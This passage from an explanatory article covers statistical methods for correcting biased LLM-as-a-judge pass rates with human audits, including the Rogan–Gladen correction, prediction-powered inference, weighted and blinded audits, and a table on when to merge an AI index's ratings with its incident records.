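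The other method, the Rogan–Gladen correction, comes from medical testing. It uses the judge's *sensitivity*, the share of good outputs it passes (68/70 = 0.97), and its *specificity*, the share of bad outputs it fails (16/30 = 0.53). The corrected rate is (0.80 + 0.53 − 1) / (0.97 + 0.53 − 1) = 66%.

| Method | Estimated pass rate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 80% | 1.3 points |
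| Audit alone | 70% | 4.6 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 68% | 4.0 points |
| Tuned version | 69% | 3.8 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | 66% | About 7 points |

Using the judge's ratings alone gives the smallest standard error but the least believable estimate. Scoring another million outputs would shrink the standard error almost to zero without removing the bias. The Rogan–Gladen correction is less precise than ignoring the judge, because it divides by a number close to 0.5, which roughly doubles any error in the numerator. Chen and colleagues prove that, in large samples, the correction is always less precise than prediction-powered inference.

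### What the audit has to get right

The simplest way to keep the correction fair is to audit outputs at random. A developer may prefer to check the outputs the model was least confident about, but *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that this can miss errors the model made confidently. Selecting outputs this way also distorts the average. Suppose 800 of 1,000 outputs look easy and 80% of them are right, while 200 look hard and 30% of them are right. The true rate is 70%, but an audit of 50 from each group would find 40 + 15 = 55 right out of 100, or 55%.

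Weighting each audited output by the number of outputs it represents fixes this. Each audited easy output represents 16 outputs (800/50) and each hard one represents 4 (200/50), so the estimate is (40 × 16 + 15 × 4)/1,000 = 70%. This method requires the developer to know every output's chance of selection, and that chance must be above zero.

With weights, a targeted audit can require fewer human labels than a random one. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses automated judges' scores to decide which Arena comparisons people should label. The method needed about 870 labels to reach a set precision, compared with about 1,100 for the best competing method. Its confidence intervals also remain valid if the developer keeps checking the results and stops once they are precise enough, whereas ordinary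 intervals generally do not.

Auditors should be blinded as well, because the method treats their verdicts as the truth. If knowing the outcome makes them 5 points too harsh, the corrected rate will be about 5 points too low. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) illustrates a blinded audit with a made-up student project. The student tests a feature that makes a chatbot write more plainly, but the judge prefers long answers and finds no benefit. The student then labels 15 random answers from each version without knowing which version wrote them, and the corrected results show that the feature helps.

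Each model also needs its own audit, because a judge may make different errors on different models. In the next example, the judge overrates model A by 12 points and model B by 4.

| Invented comparison | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's pass rate | 80% | 76% |
| Corrected with the model's own audit | 68% | 72% |
| Corrected with A's audit | 68% | 64% |

Reusing A's audit would make B look worse than A when it is better. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found a similar reversal in real data, using the Rogan–Gladen correction with a shared audit. The paper recommends first reporting the judge's sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 for each model, where 0 means the judge does no better than chance. On biology questions, one judge scored 0.38 when grading Qwen 2.5 but only 0.09 when grading Gemma 3. Where a judge scores as low as 0.09, a developer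 should rely mostly on the human labels.

The audit and the final score should also refer to the same unit. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) adapts the method for search engines, where people label single documents but the developer wants a score for each query. A similar mismatch arises when a developer audits an agent's individual steps but wants a success rate for whole tasks.

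Prediction-powered inference can also improve incident records. If software labels a database's entries by type of harm, people can check a random sample and use the results to correct the totals. This can't correct for harms missing from the database. Using the method on panel ratings of companies would require establishing the true quality of a random sample of companies, perhaps by inspecting them for weeks. With only nine companies, it would make more sense to inspect them all.

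### When to merge and when to publish both

A rating and a record are worth combining if they measure the same quality, their errors are independent, and someone knows roughly how noisy each one is. The noisier measure should get less weight. With the risks used earlier, a year's accidents have a correlation of only about 0.17 with how careful a developer is. Suppose a blinded panel's grades have a correlation of 0.71 with the same quality. Adding the accidents with the best weight would raise that correlation by less than 0.01. Putting both measures on the same scale and averaging them equally would lower it to 0.59.

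If these conditions don't hold, an index should include the rating and the record as separate figures. The World Bank doesn't even merge its own six governance scores. Jiang and colleagues explain that an overall index would be too broad to interpret, and that the scores are correlated partly because many sources contribute to more than one of them. They also see a separate role for perceptions, which can cover matters that leave no written record, such as corruption, and are harder to manipulate than a list of official policies.

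An AI index that publishes both ratings and records should state when the reviewers graded each company, which incidents they knew about, and how much people used the company's models. Readers can then work out which row of this table applies.

| Pattern | Possible explanations | What to do | Merge? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating and record agree, and the raters had not seen the record | Real quality, or a source that both used | Check for shared sources | Yes, giving the noisier measure less weight |
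| Rating and record agree, but the raters had seen the record | Real quality, outcome contamination or both | Don't treat the agreement as confirmation; collect blinded grades | No |
| Good rating, bad record | Bad luck, heavy use, better detection, or practices that are good only on paper | Adjust for exposure and detection; find out whether a safeguard failed | No |
| Poor rating, clean record | Good luck, light use, unreported harm, harsh raters or a company that discloses little | Check exposure, reporting and the raters' standards; give little credit for a short clean record | No |
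| Ratings fall while the record stays the same | Harsher raters, or a decline that the record doesn't capture | Have raters regrade old files; look for other records | No, publish both trends |
| Record worsens while ratings stay the same | More use, more reporting, or a decline that raters can't see | Divide by exposure; apply one reporting threshold to all years | No, publish both trends |
| An automated judge disagrees with a random, blinded audit of the same model's work | Errors by the judge | Correct the judge's scores with the audit | Yes, by prediction-powered inference |
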